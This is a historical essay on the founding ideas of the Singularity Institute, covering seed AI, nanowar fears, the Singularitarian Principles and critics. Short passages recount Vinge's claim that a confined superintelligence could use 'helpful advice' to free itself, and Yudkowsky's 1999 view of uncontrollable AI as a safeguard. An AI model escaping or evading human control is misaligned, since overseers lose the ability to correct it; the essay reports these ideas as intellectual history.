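# The founding and early mission of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, 2000–2008

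## What was the Singularity Institute, and what ideas did it start from?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American charity that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded in Georgia in July 2000. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013. The founders wanted to build an artificial intelligence that could improve itself past the human level, and they were in a hurry because they feared that nanotechnological weapons would destroy humanity first. Within about five years, the institute was telling the public that a self-improving AI with the wrong goals was itself the main danger. In 2025, Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published a book about that danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

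The main question about the institute's early history is how it moved from the first position to the second. Both positions draw on the same few ideas, most of which predate the institute.

### Good's explosion and Vinge's Singularity

The oldest of these ideas comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself, which could then design a still better one. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

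Good did not develop the proviso further. He mainly favoured building such a machine, and opened by stating that human survival depends on building one early. To value the machine, he took a colleague's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world and suggested a figure a million times as large, "although the sign is uncertain".

The institute took the word "singularity" in its name from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called this event a singularity because human models of the future would stop working at that point. John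 von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for the runaway pace of technology in general, but Vinge tied it to superhuman minds, which he considered the essence of the singularity.

Vinge saw several ways that superhuman intelligence might arise. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might "wake up". People might also become superhumanly intelligent themselves, by linking closely to computers or altering their own biology. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building an AI from scratch, but the institute's founders took the opposite view.

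Vinge was also far gloomier than Good. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that locking it up would fail, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. Building strict rules into it would also fail, because the rules would make it less able and competitors would build the unrestricted version. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. Anyone who took the word "Singularity" from Vinge could have found these warnings alongside it seven years before the institute existed, so their first appearance in print was not what later changed the founders' minds.

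### A narrow sense of "Singularity"

Readers who know the word "singularity" today probably know it from the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, who uses it more broadly. He argues from the history of technology as a whole that progress feeds on itself and follows smooth exponential curves. The best known of these is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He concludes that one can extend the curves to predict when machines will reach a given level of capability.

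In *The Plan to Singularity*, the strategy document that proposed the institute, Yudkowsky (2000) defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence". This definition describes an event rather than a trend, and a particular group of people might bring it about sooner or later depending on what they do. Yudkowsky called the Plan an "interventionist timeline" and warned that its dates were targets, not a projection. Elsewhere in the Plan, he set a more demanding goal for Singularitarians (his word for people who work to bring the Singularity about). They should aim for the existence of at least one smarter-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe.

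In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) later distinguished these uses. He associated Kurzweil with accelerating change, Vinge with an "event horizon" beyond which nobody can predict, and Good and himself with the intelligence explosion. These ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, extending Moore's Law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge's claim that prediction stops at that arrival. It also contradicts Good's intelligence explosion, because minds that think at the speed of transistors would not keep to a pace set by human engineers.

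The 2007 essay draws neater distinctions than the founders had, since the Plan combines Vinge's event with Good's mechanism. But it agrees with the documents of 2000 on the main point, that the institute's idea of the Singularity did not come from Moore's Law. Yudkowsky wrote on an undated page of his website that the word had "a much narrower meaning" when the institute began, and he advised readers to forget it.

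### Seed AI

In Good's argument, the intelligence explosion starts once people have built a machine cleverer than any human. He spent most of his paper on how they might build it. His best guess was a vast network of artificial neurons, which an instructor would teach much as one teaches a child. Yudkowsky proposed starting with a less intelligent machine, which would do part of the work of reaching human level itself. This "seed AI", as he described it in the Plan, would be "initially dumber than human" but able to redesign itself, and then to use the intelligence it had gained to redesign itself again. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement.

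A seed AI has to improve the part of itself that thinks up improvements. Suppose a program's only skill is making other programs faster, and it can test a thousand variants of a routine overnight. Its programmers have it work on its own search procedure, and by morning it has found a variant that can test two thousand. The next night, it finds a rule for spotting hopeless variants early, which the earlier version would have missed, and the night after that it uses the rule. An ordinary compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) can also process its own code, and it may run faster afterwards, but its translations are no better than before, so a second pass gains nothing.

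The choice of programming as the skill is close to Yudkowsky's own thinking. He regarded source code as an AI's natural habitat, and compared human programmers, who have no brain area for code as they do for sight, to blind painters. He considered the best existing example of a seed AI to be Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had made discoveries no human had made, in areas from game-playing to chip design.

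Good's argument shows that the second machine can be better than the first, but not that the tenth step will be as large or as easy as the second. In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky stated the condition for the loop to keep going by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. Let k be the average number of further improvements, of similar size, that each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.9, one initial improvement leads to ten in all and the process dies out. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred. An explosion needs k to stay above one until the machine reaches physical limits, and nobody could measure k in 2000 because no such program existed.

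The founders expected it to be well above one. In a mailing-list post headed *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that, given one "planetary computing network, some open-source seed AI code" and a nanotechnology laboratory with a poorly secured internet connection, it would all be over before anyone had time to panic, though he added, "Or at least that's the idea."

### Molecular nanotechnology, grey goo and nanowar

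The laboratory in that post was there to let the AI act on the physical world. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, had made molecular nanotechnology famous with his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed machines the size of large molecules, called assemblers, that would build objects by placing atoms and molecules one after another. With the right instructions, they could cheaply and flawlessly make almost anything that chemistry allows, including more assemblers. If each assembler copied itself every hour, one would become about 280 trillion in two days, as long as the raw material lasted.

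Two different disasters follow from this, and writers often confuse them. Grey goo is an accident in which a self-copying machine that can live on common materials escapes, multiplies, and turns plants, animals and people into more of itself. Nanowar is deliberate war fought with weapons that do what their owners want, and that assemblers make faster and in greater quantities than any arms factory could. Engineers can guard against grey goo by designing replicators that need a rare ingredient or an outside signal, but that does nothing to stop a government that wants the weapons. In the founding plan, nanowar was the greatest danger, and the remedy was an AI that arrived first.

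No one had built an assembler in 2000, and some chemists doubted that anyone could. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003 that such assemblers were physically impossible, but Drexler stood by his design. The founders had sided with Drexler well before then, and if he was wrong, their reason for haste was much weaker.

### Extropians, Foresight and SL4

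These ideas circulated in a small community that communicated mostly by e-mail. The founders' largest meeting place was the discussion list of the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who became the institute's director of research in 2007, described the Extropians in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) as "computer geeks and general high-tech freaks" centred in California, who wanted every technology as fast as possible and would have liked to get rid of governments too. Yudkowsky fitted in well enough; his e-mail signature in 1999 mentioned that he voted for Libertarians. He announced the Plan on the list the day he finished it.

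The Foresight Institute was more respectable. Drexler, Christine Peterson and James Bennett had founded it in 1986 to promote nanotechnology and prepare for it, and Yudkowsky was one of its Senior Associates. In 2001 the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's long treatise on how to give an AI lasting good will toward humans. Drexler wrote in an endorsement in the opening pages that the Singularity Institute had begun to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future".

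The founders opened their own mailing list, SL4, in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised to measure how much future change a person can accept without alarm. People at level zero are comfortable with everyday technology. People at level three are not alarmed by nanotechnology or human-equivalent AI, and people at level four are not alarmed by the Singularity and the end of human life as anyone has known it. According to Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, readers can find their own level by noticing which levels seem boring, since those are below it, and which look flaky, since those are above it.

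Yudkowsky explained in a post titled *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale was supposed to measure what no longer shocked a person. He placed New Age believers at about minus three, since pyramids could still impress them, and conceded that nearly everybody used the levels for what fascinated them instead. Naming the mailing list SL4 signaled to newcomers that its members would not stop to argue about whether any of this was possible. SL4's chat-room page was somewhat more welcoming to beginners than the list, but it warned that the helpful stranger who answered them might think the Singularity was "a kind of fish".

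### The founders

Eliezer Yudkowsky was born in Chicago in September 1979 and was twenty when the institute was founded. He had left school before high school because of poor health, never went to college, and taught himself what he knew of AI and cognitive science. He wrote the institute's plans and most of its technical documents in the early years, so the record of the founders' beliefs is largely in his words.

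Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) founded the institute with Yudkowsky and provided the money to start it. Yudkowsky had proposed an institute online half a year earlier, in the Plan, but it needed funding to pay salaries.

### A short chronology, 1996–2008

The dates here follow Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which others compiled later from the institute's web pages, mailing list archives and tax returns.

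| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 1996 | Yudkowsky, aged seventeen, writes the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity". |
| 1 January 2000 | He publishes the Plan. |
| 6 February 2000 | The first message goes out on SL4. |
| 27 July 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the institute. |
| 15 June 2001 | Version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* appears. |
| March 2004 | Tyler Emerson becomes executive director. |
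| 2 February 2005 | The institute moves from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. |
| 13 May 2006 | The first Singularity Summit, a public conference, takes place at Stanford University. |
| 2007 | The institute changes the purpose it states on its tax return; the new wording puts "safe, stable" before "self-modifying". |
| 2008 | The book *Global Catastrophic Risks* appears, with a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI as a danger and as a remedy. |

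The sources behind such a list are not equally reliable. Mailing-list posts are the best evidence of what somebody believed on a given day, because the archives keep them as they were sent. Plans and web pages give the fullest statements, but their writers could revise them later. The surviving text of the Plan is version 1.0.10, which Yudkowsky last changed in April 2001, and a note at the top marks much of it as obsolete. *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, the announcement he sent on the first day of 2000, is therefore better evidence for the Plan's target date of 2010, and it gives the same year.

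The institute's bulletins are reliable for dates and appointments but should otherwise be read as publicity. Tax filings (Form 990, the yearly return of an American charity) are reliable for income and spending, but their short statement of purpose may be out of date, because officers can copy it from year to year after their views have changed. Later recollections shift toward what the speaker has since come to believe. For example, the president's letter in the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) presents the institute as "a leader in studying the impact of advanced artificial intelligence" since 2000, although the Plan written in 2000 proposed building an artificial intelligence.

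## What did it mean to be a Singularitarian?

The Extropian Mark Potts, who wrote under the name Mark Plus, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a Singularity. That definition covered anyone who found Vinge's argument convincing, including people who dreaded the event or didn't intend to do anything about it. Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the word for people who were trying to make the Singularity happen.

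Yudkowsky redefined "Singularitarian" on 1 January 2000, the day he published the Plan. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) quoted the older meaning, a person who "advocates the idea" that technological progress will cause a singularity. He changed the ending "-arian" to mean active support rather than belief, and "Singularity" to mean the event rather than the idea of it. A Singularitarian was now someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence, "and who works to that end".

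### The mailing list

Yudkowsky had started gathering such people nine months earlier. On 5 April 1999, he e-mailed the Extropians to announce a Singularitarian mailing list that would open on 11 April (Yudkowsky 1999, *LIST*). (The list's charter gives the opening date as Sunday 11 March, but the month is probably a slip, since 11 March was a Thursday and 11 April a Sunday.) The charter's stated purpose was to pool the "time, brains, influence, and money" of people who wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

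The new list was a response to three complaints about the Extropians list: its members rarely discussed what to do now, none of them had the resources to do anything, and too many of the posts were poor. Yudkowsky therefore approved each subscriber himself. Singularitarians had more brains than money, so he would relax the requirement of dedication for "any random millionaire" who thought he might be interested. Enthusiasts with nothing to contribute yet would face the strictest rules on spelling, reasoning and staying on topic. In the list of permitted topics, Yudkowsky also wrote that a member should get at least 80% support in a vote before writing "Singularitarians think".

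The charter excluded philosophy, ethics and the question "whether a future is desirable in principle" from the list, except for brief mentions that bore on an immediate proposal. People who joined to help build a superintelligence therefore could not regularly discuss there whether it would be good for anyone. Members could still debate these questions on the Extropians list, but Yudkowsky treated that debate as separate from the practical work.

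### The four principles that defined the word

In an early draft of the Principles, Yudkowsky tried to make every principle an absolute test that would apply even to a Singularitarian AI. He had to qualify most of them so heavily that they stopped being interesting. He kept four as parts of the definition and five more as descriptions of what most adherents had in common.

The principle Yudkowsky named *Singularity* concerns what a person expects to happen, and it requires very little. He thought that someone who expected an economic boom that ended poverty should put in about as much effort as someone who expected the whole planet to become computers. But he admitted that the stronger vision changes people more in practice. A person who spends years imagining a mind more rational than any human starts to notice his own irrational habits and can try to correct them.

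*Activism* is the principle that separates Yudkowsky's Singularitarian from Mark Plus's. Yudkowsky treated it as a matter of degree, in which helping when a chance comes along counts for 25%, looking for chances for 50%, and planning and creating them for 80%. He allowed that many adherents had nothing to do yet except wait, but they needed the will to act.

Under the principle of *Ultratechnology*, the Singularity has to be a natural event that people bring about by technical means. Yudkowsky counted pressing a button as technology and chanting a spell as magic. Religious people could be Singularitarians, but he asked them to mention their religious reasons at most once and keep them out of the engineering. He intended to be strict about this because he expected "a lot of loonies" if the movement ever became widely known.

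*Globalism* required a Singularitarian to share the fate of everyone else. Yudkowsky compared this to the word "libertarian", which describes someone who wants liberty for a whole society, for whatever reason, and not only for himself. A woman who works toward a Singularity because she hopes to be the first person to copy her mind into a computer, and so rule the universe, is not a Singularitarian. She would meet the condition if she worked toward a Singularity that she believed would kill everybody, herself included.

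### The five that described its adherents

*Apotheosis* is the hope that the Singularity will give every human being endless life and growth. Yudkowsky wrote that 150,000 people die every day, and that he could face this and every other evil because he was working to stop all of it permanently. He added that apotheosis could never be promised, since superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of humans and might use them for spare atoms.

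*Solidarity* argues for building a superintelligence quickly. Yudkowsky reasoned that sooner or later someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, so people can choose only which comes first, and a superintelligence might at least have a conscience. He thought delay would not change that choice, and people now living would die of old age in the meantime. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay alive. He even argued that creating a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity might be a goal all humans could share, because dying to create something better would be less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnology war.

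Yudkowsky based the principle of *Intelligence* on the argument that humanity at every earlier stage would have got the deepest moral questions wrong, because it lacked arguments that came later. He saw no reason to think his own time was different, and concluded that creating better minds was more important than acting on any existing human moral theory. He also relied on this principle to keep the movement sane, writing that he might be a fanatic but would not be a stupid one.

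*Independence* meant that no one, including Yudkowsky and the institute, had authority over other Singularitarians. In his example, Alice has money, Bob has a plan, and Carol has the skill to carry it out. Alice pays Bob a million dollars, and Bob hires Carol. Yudkowsky held that Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because each is using the others to reach their own goal. He conceded that this principle might reflect his personal philosophy more than the other principles did.

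*Nonsuppression* barred adherents from trying to stop the development of other people's technologies. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead to a short war across the whole planet, but he gave several reasons for not campaigning against it. For every person who fears nanotechnology and loves AI, there is probably another with the opposite view, and if each sabotages the other, both lose. A ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists. A law against nanotechnology would make laws against AI more likely. And nobody with a merely human mind could be sure which technologies the future needed. He made exceptions for governments stopping dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed, and for adherents acting against a project that attacked their own.

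Nonsuppression is more important to the founders' reasoning than it seems. A person who fears nanowar can try to slow nanotechnology down or try to get something else built first. Yudkowsky ruled out slowing it down, which left only trying to build AI first. Without his reasons against a ban, the case for building an AI in a hurry is much weaker, even if he was right about nanowar.

### What changed in later versions

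The archived text of the Principles is version 1.0.2, which Yudkowsky revised on 19 April 2001, and it does not mark the changes. He had already said in October 2000 that the Principles needed revision. A subscriber to the Extropians list had praised an old version of the Extropians' own principles, and Yudkowsky invited her to look at his before rereading them himself and noticing the need.

The clearest signs of revision are the remarks on Friendly AI. Under "Apotheosis," Yudkowsky recalls once being sure that a superintelligence would be ethical, and says that the invention of Friendly AI has made things more complicated. Under "Globalism," he suggests that a Friendly AI might respect every individual's choices. By April 2001 he had become less certain that a superintelligence would be kind, but in the same version he still wants the Singularity as fast as possible, names nanowar as the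 most likely disaster, and opposes regulation.

### How the creed shaped the Plan

The Plan turned the creed into a programme for an institute. When Yudkowsky announced it, he listed "memetic issues" among its subjects, alongside technology and organisation. A meme is an idea viewed as something that spreads from mind to mind, and memetics, for him, meant deciding who should hear about the Singularity, in what order, and in what words.

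For the safest path, Yudkowsky wanted rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in seed AI, and owners of supercomputers who would believe too or "turn a blind eye" when it was time to run the final program. He also wanted no interference from politicians and no television programmes about the Singularity. He doubted this could last, because the idea was so striking that others would spread it if the Singularitarians did not. So the institute would first write for technology enthusiasts, in places such as the website Slashdot and the science fiction magazine *Analog*, and try to win over the general public only when it had to. Yudkowsky guessed that it would take at least a thousand readers to produce one helpful Singularitarian, or perhaps a hundred if the readers were already used to ideas like nanotechnology.

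The rule for these articles was that a reader who later learned the whole story should not feel deceived. Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule, which would frighten most newcomers. An introductory article could leave that out and speak vaguely of help from benevolent, smarter minds, so that each reader pictured as much as he could accept, but it could not describe a few enhanced humans making scientific discoveries, because Yudkowsky did not expect that. He also recommended presenting the hopes before the risks, so that readers who already cared about the hopes would find the risks easier to accept. He admitted that one could see this as leading readers "down the garden path", and he ruled out using their hopes to persuade them that there were no risks.

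Much of this writing was meant to raise money. Foundations tie most grants to particular projects, whereas a rich individual can pay for anything, so Yudkowsky thought only individuals could fund the later stages. He wanted the institute to become the "Silicon Crusade", the favourite charity of every technology millionaire. Approaching them directly would not work, since most had a policy of calling people rather than taking calls. The institute would have to publish articles they might read and wait for them to get in touch.

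He also feared what donors might do once they were on the board. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the AI is almost ready to run, and board members who had merely thought the Singularity sounded cool lose their nerve or demand changes to the AI's design. He therefore wanted most of the board to be Singularitarians, and he wanted the engineers to be free to leave and take the code with them. His first answer to who should decide how to program the final AI was "Well, me, of course", and his more general answer was whoever understood the AI best. He thought that either a vote or a government decision would turn an engineering question into a political one. This approach applied the principle of Independence to staffing, and it left people outside the project with no say in a decision that would affect all of them.

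Yudkowsky told Singularitarians to be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI, and to evade any regulations that passed. He thought a complete ban was unlikely in the United States, but suggested keeping copies of the work in several other countries and being prepared to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. As a last resort, programmers could contribute anonymously over encrypted connections. He had already given up a plan to run the final AI on computers all over the internet, largely because such a public project would attract protest and legislation.

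These were contingency plans for a large open-source project, and much of their detail lost its purpose when the institute dropped the open-source method soon after its founding. The attitude behind them still matters because it follows directly from Nonsuppression. It is also the position Yudkowsky later reversed most completely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares call for governments to halt the development of superintelligence by international agreement.

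### Was it a religion?

Critics have often called the Singularity a religious idea. In 2008, the science journalist John Horgan wrote in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "a religious rather than a scientific vision", and borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds". In the rapture, Jesus takes believers up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky had tried to prevent this comparison with the principle of Ultratechnology, and he was partly right. The seed AI argument doesn't depend on a supernatural power or on anyone's faith, and people can test whether a program can keep improving itself by trying to build one that does. The rapture also takes only believers, whereas the principle of Globalism includes everyone. Kurzweil answered criticism like Horgan's by pointing to the data on exponential growth in computing. That defence was little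 use to the institute, because its idea of the Singularity did not rest on Moore's Law.

Yudkowsky also insisted that his principles were not articles of faith, and that people could reject most of them and still be Singularitarians. *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an undated guide for newcomers from the early years of the movement, made the same point. Its editor, Gordon Worley, wrote that the Principles were just Yudkowsky's ideas about how Singularitarians should be, and that an adherent who could not answer an objection would admit it. But Worley also told readers that Singularitarians considered the Singularity inevitable, and he urged anyone who found it frightening not to block their efforts, a request that is hard to reconcile with being fully open to objections.

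What the movement offered its members also resembled religion, and the principle of Ultratechnology does not change that. The principle of Apotheosis includes the promise, or at least the hope, of eternal life and an end to suffering. Yudkowsky wrote that working toward it had freed him from the ordinary guilt of living in a rich country, and the Plan asked writers to make people feel "the holiness of creating a new mind". This doesn't make the forecast false, but it is a good reason to check it carefully, because people who want something that much are likely to be poor judges of whether it is coming.

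Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science writer, makes a broader version of this criticism in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes the futures that Silicon Valley's leaders promise as an ideology of technological salvation, which turns every problem into one that technology can solve and offers an escape from all limits, including death. The Principles fit this description closely. Yudkowsky wrote that he was on track to solve "quite literally, all the problems of the world" with a single invention. Yudkowsky would reply that a greater intelligence differs from other inventions because it can work on all the remaining problems. That reply depends on the claim that people stay poor or at war for lack of intelligence, which he assumed more than he argued for.

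The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to singularitarianism on political grounds. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they group it with six related movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism and effective altruism, and argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and now drive the race to build general AI. There is evidence for their concern in Extropianism, the parent movement of singularitarianism. Goertzel retold an exchange in which the critic Mark Dery refused to compare people at the bottom of society with failed strains of reptiles, and the roboticist Hans Moravec replied, "But I would." Goertzel thought this made Extropianism look like a dangerous fringe philosophy.

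The charge fits the Principles less well. Yudkowsky made Globalism part of the definition to keep out people who wanted a Singularity for a chosen few, and wrote that if they took over the word, others would "correctly" call Singularitarians Nazis. Solidarity is a bigger problem for him. Globalism guarantees that everyone will share the same fate, but not a good one, and Yudkowsky was willing to consider a future in which a better species replaced humanity. Someone who had never heard of the movement could reasonably object to that future, even if it treated everyone equally.

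Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, focuses more on who gains from the Singularity. He calls it the "guiding metaphysical desire" behind the push for general AI, and argues that developing AI helps establish the business corporation as the main authority in society. The institute, as planned in 2000, is an awkward example because Yudkowsky proposed a charity with open accounts and rejected venture capital. But he also planned to raise money from technology millionaires and keep politicians out of the institute's decisions, so Davis's concern about who would be in charge still applies.

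### What became of the word

The strict meaning did not last. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil titled a chapter "Ich bin ein Singularitarian" and applied the word to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. A reader could meet that standard without doing any work toward the Singularity. Kurzweil's book reached far more people than the Principles, and his usage brought the word back close to Mark Plus's original meaning.

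Later writers have mostly followed him in some way. In *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian* (2016), a transhumanist rejects the label because he takes the Singularity to mean accelerating technological change, which he considers neither good nor evil in itself and so not worth advocating. This is a fair objection to Kurzweil's Singularity, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's, which is a particular event that a person might have reasons to want. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, a writer who still prints "singularitarian" on his business card uses the word for a set of views about the possible arrival of general AI.

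The institute does not seem to have announced that it was giving the word up, so the best evidence is indirect. *Singularitarianism*, an entry on Yudkowsky's discussion site LessWrong, was last edited in January 2013, the month the institute took "Singularity" out of its own name. The entry describes the activist meaning in the past tense, as something from "early on", and reports that Yudkowsky had suggested, perhaps as a joke, that people who still held to it should call themselves "Elder Singularitarians". Kurzweil's popularity was probably a major reason the institute gave the word up, but the word had also become awkward for it. Yudkowsky had used "Singularitarian" for someone who wanted the Singularity as soon as possible, and by 2013 the institute was warning about what might happen if it came too soon. Yudkowsky later moved the Principles to a section of his website for obsolete writings.

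## Why did the founding plan fear nanotechnology more than AI?

The founders wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology for two reasons given in the Plan. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnological weapons would lack the features that have kept nuclear weapons from being used since 1945, and that only a smarter-than-human mind could end the danger permanently.

### Why deterrence would fail

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the usual account of why nuclear weapons deter. The weapons are cheap, light, and easy to hide, protect and deliver. An attacker who wants to disarm a nuclear power has to find and destroy nearly all of its weapons, which is much harder than keeping a few safe. The result is mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after an all-out attack on its own forces, so neither gains by striking first.

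In a post to the Extropians list in January 1999, a year before the Plan, Yudkowsky named four ways nanotechnology would differ from nuclear weapons. It would be far more destructive, a country could develop it with less visible warning, it would be better suited to a first strike, and whoever used it would have more to gain. "MAD won't work," he concluded. If a rival's weapons could destroy a country's forces before they could respond, holding fire would no longer be safe. He also thought that a nuclear power might attack a country close to having nanoweapons while the attacker's missiles were still useful.

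He took some of this from "Nanotechnology and International Security", a paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud in the Foresight Institute archives, which he called the only halfway sane analysis he had seen. Gubrud argued that if AI fully automated military production, two roughly equal rivals would each feel pressure to start building first. Once they had rearmed and their forces were close together at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have the advantage. Older weapons, including nuclear ones, would become vulnerable to new kinds of attack.

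Some people at Foresight hoped for "active shields", defensive nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous ones. Yudkowsky accepted that these might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but he expected weapons designed to beat the shields to succeed every time. Later that month, he told another subscriber, Billy Brown, that an attacker could also use nuclear weapons against a shield.

In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) described what might happen if Zyvex, a company trying to build the first assembler, succeeded. The US government would probably confiscate the technology, then either conquer the world or keep it secret. If the secret got out, somebody might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He expected this to end in a dictatorship or a nanowar.

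If assemblers work as Drexler described, the argument that they would weaken deterrence is fairly strong, but the step from there to human extinction is weaker. In the Plan, Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to picture the descent into chaos. He could not find an account of what stages nanotechnology would go through, or how long the software for each would take. He was also inconsistent about the odds, writing that the future, if nobody intervened, "ends with the world being destroyed", but a few paragraphs later claiming only a "significant probability" that humanity would be wiped out.

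### Why AI counted as the remedy

In March 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) wished a correspondent luck in preventing a nanowar but called the task "hopeless" in the long run. He thought such efforts could at most allow more time to develop an AI.

In the August 1999 exchange, a subscriber who wrote as den Otter objected that a superintelligent AI might be more dangerous than any nanoweapon. He thought that people could trick, avoid or destroy nanotechnological goo because it is stupid, whereas a superintelligence would keep inventing new ways to get through their defences. It would also have a will of its own and might not have a conscience.

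Yudkowsky replied that the extra power made little difference, because a person who has been shot is as dead as one who has been nuked. He thought the important difference was that an AI can have a conscience, a point he later put into the principle of Solidarity. This is a reasonable way to compare two things that could each kill everyone. But it shows only that an AI might be good, and he did not estimate how likely that was.

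Yudkowsky worried about "AI abuse", and wondered whether he worried enough. Den Otter had suggested that the military might get a working AI first and put it in a cruise missile. Yudkowsky hoped that a self-improving AI would jump so sharply from below human intelligence to far above it that nobody would have time to misuse it, because the early versions would be too stupid to be a major threat and the final ones too intelligent for anyone to control. So in 1999 he saw an AI that nobody could control as protection against military misuse. He had told Brown in January that keeping the AI itself sane was mostly a matter of not doing stupid things.

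### The CRNS dates

To decide which technologies could arrive in time, Yudkowsky gave each one a "CRNS" ("Current Rate No Singularity") date, the year it would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and nobody intervened. Each date also assumes that none of the other technologies has arrived. The date for AI, for example, assumes that programmers don't have computers built by nanotechnology.

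| Technology | CRNS date in the Plan |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2012 (50% point), then 2010 or earlier |
| Adults with brains modified to make them more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| People with brains modified in childhood start to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) | 2040 |
| Uploading available everywhere | 2060 |

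Yudkowsky began his estimate of when nanotechnology would arrive with a 1995 *Wired* article that quoted Drexler as predicting 2015. He combined this with other experts' guesses and gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015. He later shifted the 50% point earlier, to 2010 or before, because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments.

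The dates are meant to show how much a technology would have to speed up. AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, but Yudkowsky considered it easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate, so he thought a target of 2005 to 2010 was plausible. Uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to accelerate, so he ruled it out. He preferred AI to modified adults because people could speed it up more easily, even though its date was five years later. In the August exchange, he had pointed out that work on human brains requires a hospital, neuroimaging equipment and a specialised laboratory, while people could at least try to run an AI on a network of home computers.

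Den Otter thought that Yudkowsky had dismissed uploading too quickly. The 2040 date assumed no nanotechnology, but if assemblers arrived around 2015 and were as powerful as Yudkowsky claimed, people might be able to upload themselves by 2020, as early as they could build an AI. Yudkowsky answered with a second set of dates, which he called "NRNS" and counted from the arrival of nanotechnology. He expected goo designed for military attack after three months, spaceships after six months, shields against grey goo after a year, a working lunar colony after two years and uploading after four. Uploading would therefore come too late, more than three years after the weapons. This answers den Otter if the order is right, but Yudkowsky did not explain how he reached any of these intervals.

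The 2040 date was not well supported either. Yudkowsky had attributed it to an article by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, but den Otter read the article and couldn't find it there. Yudkowsky checked and agreed, and also noticed that Merkle was describing how to map the brain's wiring, not how to upload a person. He was still fairly sure he had seen the estimate somewhere, and he used 2040 again in the Plan. The mistake probably made little difference to his conclusion, because the date for uploading would have had to be twenty years earlier just to match the one for AI.

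### The decision example

Yudkowsky called the skill of choosing between possible futures "navigation". The method is to give each future a value and estimate its probability under each possible action. One then multiplies the values by the probabilities, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. In his example, action 1 leads to a 30% chance of nanowar and a 50% chance of a Singularity, and with action 2 these chances are 20% and 45%.

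The example does not include values, so suppose that a Singularity is worth 1, a nanowar is worth −d, and every other future is worth 0. The totals are then:

- Action 1: 0.50 − 0.30d
- Action 2: 0.45 − 0.20d

Compared with action 1, action 2 lowers the chance of a Singularity by five percentage points and the chance of a nanowar by ten, so it is better whenever d is greater than 0.5. If a nanowar is as bad as a Singularity is good (d = 1), action 2 scores 0.25 and action 1 scores 0.20. Under this method, the action that makes a Singularity most likely is therefore not always the best one. This fits Yudkowsky's first rule of navigation, "Don't toast the planet".

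He said he had never used the arithmetic. He thought rough estimates were usually enough, and that if small changes in them changed the answer, people should decide some other way.

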